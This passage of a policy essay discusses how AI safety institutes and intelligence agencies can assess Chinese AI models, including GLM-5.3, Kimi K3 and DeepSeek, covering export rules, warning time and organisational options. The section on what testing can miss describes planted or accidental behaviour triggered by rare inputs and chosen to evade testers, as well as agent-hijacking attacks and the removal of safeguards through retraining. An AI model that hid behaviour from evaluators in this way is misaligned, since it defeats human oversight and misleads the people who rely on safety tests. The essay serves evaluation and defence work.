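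A limit based on model size would be a poor match for the danger. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, while GLM-5.3, which is much better at writing exploits, has about 700 billion, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. But the draft would also restrict AI techniques for finding software flaws and ban the export of techniques for generating malicious code. GLM-5.3's successor might fall under one of those entries instead, depending on how they are defined.

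A ban on releasing dangerous models would weaken the argument less than it first seems, because it would also stop foreign criminals from downloading GLM-5.3's successor. It would harm forecasting more, because institutes estimate the lag from released models and would have no new results to use.

### What testing can miss

Ordinary evaluations can miss some behaviour, as the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee warned. A model may behave harmfully only in rare circumstances, either because somebody planted the behaviour or because it arose by accident in training. If the behaviour appears on one input in a million, 100,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of missing it (0.999999^100,000 ≈ 0.90). Anyone who planted it would choose circumstances that testers were even less likely to try.

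A clean result means only that testers found nothing with the methods they used, and they can find more by looking for specific problems and putting in more effort. Outside researchers added politically sensitive words to ordinary requests and discovered that DeepSeek wrote worse code on some subjects. In CAISI's tests of agent hijacking, none of 31 public attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, but it held out for less time than American closed models did against an automated system that searched for attacks tailored to each model.

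Institutes also test one version of a model while the public uses many. A company can download an open-weight model, adapt it, rename it and sell it inside another product without disclosing its origin. Özcan and colleagues point out that even well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards by retraining it, and that standard evaluations often don't reveal this.

Secret intelligence is a poor substitute for testing here. A source in the laboratory might know about a planted behaviour, but if the behaviour arose by accident, even the developer may not know about it. Intelligence would be most useful for identifying the circumstances in which the behaviour might appear, so that evaluators could test those thousands of times instead of relying on chance.

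### Whether a warning leaves time to act

An institute may finish its tests too late. Özcan and colleagues warn that governments may not learn that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold until after it has been released and misused. The House Homeland Security Committee says that removing an open-weight model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

Attackers need time as well. They have to rent or buy suitable chips, build software around the model and choose a target, while defenders can use the same weights to look for flaws in their own systems. A warning three weeks after release is therefore still worth having. But most of the useful warning time comes from American models, or from a developer that delays releasing its weights, as Z.ai did.

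Early warning can also go unused. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee called equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecoms manufacturers, a direct threat to American networks. Small phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Better intelligence would hardly have helped, since the government already had the warning.

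### When American models stop being a guide

The forecast from American models assumes that Chinese laboratories will acquire the same skills later, at a fairly steady lag. Z.ai's experience shows how that timing can be wrong. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and the model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain to post-training, the stages that follow the long first phase of training. Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find software flaws, but wrote that its cyber skill still developed faster than expected. If Z.ai misjudged the pace of its own work, an outside analyst watching for a large new training run could hardly have predicted it better.

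The skill was no surprise, because Mythos Preview already had it. American models would give no warning if a Chinese model acquired a dangerous skill that none of them had shown. That could happen if a Chinese laboratory had data that American companies lack, or found a method they had not tried. It would also happen if China took the lead, because American models would then acquire dangerous skills after Chinese models did.

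Such a change might be hard to see in an overall score. American models could still be ahead on average while a Chinese model led in one dangerous skill. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 already beat American models at finding known flaws. Institutes should track the lag separately for each dangerous skill. Barnett and Scher list how to measure an American lead as an open research question.

For institutes outside the United States, the forecast also depends on American permission. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic then disabled both for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The government later lifted the controls on Fable. A longer ban without an exception for allied governments could leave UK AISI or Japan's institute unable to test the models that indicate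 what Chinese ones will do next.

### Five hard cases

How much an institute needs intelligence depends on where the model is and who controls it. The table shows what each kind of evidence could add in five difficult cases.

| Case | Tests | Open sources | Company records | Secret intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model offered first through its developer's service | A partial result before the weights, a full one after | Planned release date, size and design | Which skills the developer tried to copy | Whether the date is firm and the weights will match the service |
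| Closed commercial model | What a customer could get on a given day | Prices, customers, the developer's claims | Chip purchases and rentals | Results without filters, special versions for the state |
| Model held by a military | Only the public model it may derive from | Procurement notices, army research papers | Traces of attacks on companies' systems | Who has it, what it can do and what it is for |
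| Stolen American model | Earlier results for the original | Little, unless the thief publishes it | Which files left, when and through which account | Who has it now and what they intend |
| Laboratory that stops publishing | Results for its last public model, growing older | Hiring, accounts, new buildings | Continued copying or chip purchases | Internal results and the reason for the silence |

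Kimi K3 belongs to the first row. UK AISI and CAISI handled it reasonably well, publishing preliminary results before the planned release of the weights without citing anything secret. They could also have promised a date for a second test on the weights, since a developer may change a model before publishing it. NIST updated the page on 12 August, but the results are still preliminary. Testing through a developer's own service also lets the developer see every task, so a private test may not stay private.

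With a closed commercial model, an institute can report what it got the model to do, but not what the model could do without its filters. The developer might also change the model overnight, or recognise the tester's account and treat it differently. The institute could responsibly say that "customers could do at least this much with the service in November". The developer of a closed model can still repair or withdraw it, so an institute that finds a serious danger should tell the developer before the public. If the developer doesn't respond, American officials could try the channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing set up in September (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026).

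A civilian institute has only indirect evidence about a military model. If procurement notices showed that a Chinese army unit had bought servers to run a DeepSeek model, the institute could download the public version, train it further in a secure setting and measure how much more dangerous it became. This would show what the army might achieve with modest effort, but not that it had done so. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models in breach of their licence, so it is realistic that an army would adapt public weights. The institute could publish its experiment, but any claim about what the army actually has should come from a minister or an intelligence agency, who would have to answer for evidence that outsiders can't check.

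If someone stole an American model, the institutes might know its abilities better than any spy, because they may have tested the original with its safeguards off. The theft would cut the lag to zero, so the American version would give no advance warning. The developer's records would matter most, since they could show whether the thief had taken a complete copy. If a suspicious model later appeared in public, the developer could compare its weights with the original's, because further training usually leaves a recognisable resemblance. An institute could immediately tell defenders which skills the thief had gained and leave the thief's identity to investigators. The developer might prefer silence to protect its reputation, and the police might prefer it to protect their inquiry, so the institute should agree with both in advance on when it may speak.

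Silence can be evidence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped carrying papers on nuclear fission, correctly concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin. But an AI laboratory may also go quiet because it failed, ran short of money or is waiting for an export permit. If a laboratory with a dangerous unreleased model is twice as likely to go quiet as one without, silence should raise an estimated 10% chance that a laboratory has such a model to only about 18%.

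A laboratory's last test results go out of date quickly once it stops publishing. American frontier models were gaining nearly 60 points a month on CAISI's scale. A laboratory that kept up this pace for six months without publishing would gain about 350 points, enough to multiply its models' odds of solving a task by seven or eight. An institute could responsibly publish its last measurement, the date, and a range of estimates that widens with time. It should not announce that the laboratory has fallen behind or is hiding a breakthrough unless it has better evidence than the lack of publications. A reliable secret report of a single test score would be more useful here than for any model whose weights are public.

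### Why agencies need evaluators

Agencies also need help from evaluators, because a secret score means little without others to compare it with. The imaginary engineer's unreleased model scored 9 out of 16 on ExploitBench, or 56%. An analyst who had never run the test might think that mediocre, but an evaluator would know that Mythos Preview scored 57% in CAISI's tests, and that the unreleased model might therefore match one that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release.

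Even accurate intelligence can mislead. Z.ai post-trained the base model behind GLM-5.2 to produce a new model that more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks. If a source inside the company had truthfully reported in July 2026, before the new model appeared, that Z.ai had not trained a new base model since GLM-5.2, an analyst might have concluded that nothing important was coming. An evaluator familiar with post-training would have asked what else Z.ai was doing with the existing one.

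An agency that obtained the weights of an unreleased model would also need people to run it. CNAS proposes that the Energy Department test Chinese models in a classified programme under the Genesis Mission, the department's effort to use AI in science. The department could hire its own evaluators, and the NSA already has a role in classified cyber tests. Both would still need results from many public models to interpret those from a secret one, and CAISI had compared 35 models by the time it assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro.

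### Three ways to organise the work

An institute with no access to intelligence can publish nearly all of its evidence, apart from hazardous or held-out tasks. Other researchers can repeat its tests, and a Chinese developer can dispute them in detail. The institute can employ foreign researchers and show drafts to its allies without asking an intelligence agency's permission. But it would know little about military models or laboratories that disclose nothing, and nobody would tell it where to look for hidden behaviour. Readers might also take "no released model has this skill" to mean that no model has it.

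A second option is to clear a small team, perhaps five people in an institute of a hundred, to read secret reports and suggest tests. After a tip, the institute could rent servers early or test for a particular skill. The institute would publish only its own test results, so outsiders would not have to trust the tip. It could run the extra test on every model, not just the suspect one, to avoid revealing what an agency knew. The rest of the staff would sometimes receive instructions without reasons, and a Chinese developer could dismiss any unwelcome result as the work of spies. The agency could also steer the institute by choosing which reports the five people saw.

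Moving the whole assessment into an intelligence agency would let the same analysts see test results, intercepts and chip records without waiting for a tear line. They could also test stolen weights on secure computers. This is probably the best arrangement for military models and silent laboratories. But the agency would keep most results secret by default, so software companies without clearances might receive a short summary or nothing. Outsiders could not catch a mistake like the one Japan's institute found in its own settings. Foreign institutes might also be less willing to share their findings with a spy agency than with another testing body.

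The small cleared team seems the best of the three for public warning, because an institute can test most models that private attackers can use, and an intelligence tip would mainly save time. It would not be enough for a government that needs to follow a secret military project. CNAS would instead have the Commerce Department publish its assessments and the Energy Department test in secret. Someone would still have to decide which of the Energy Department's findings the public could see, and a few cleared evaluators at CAISI could help.
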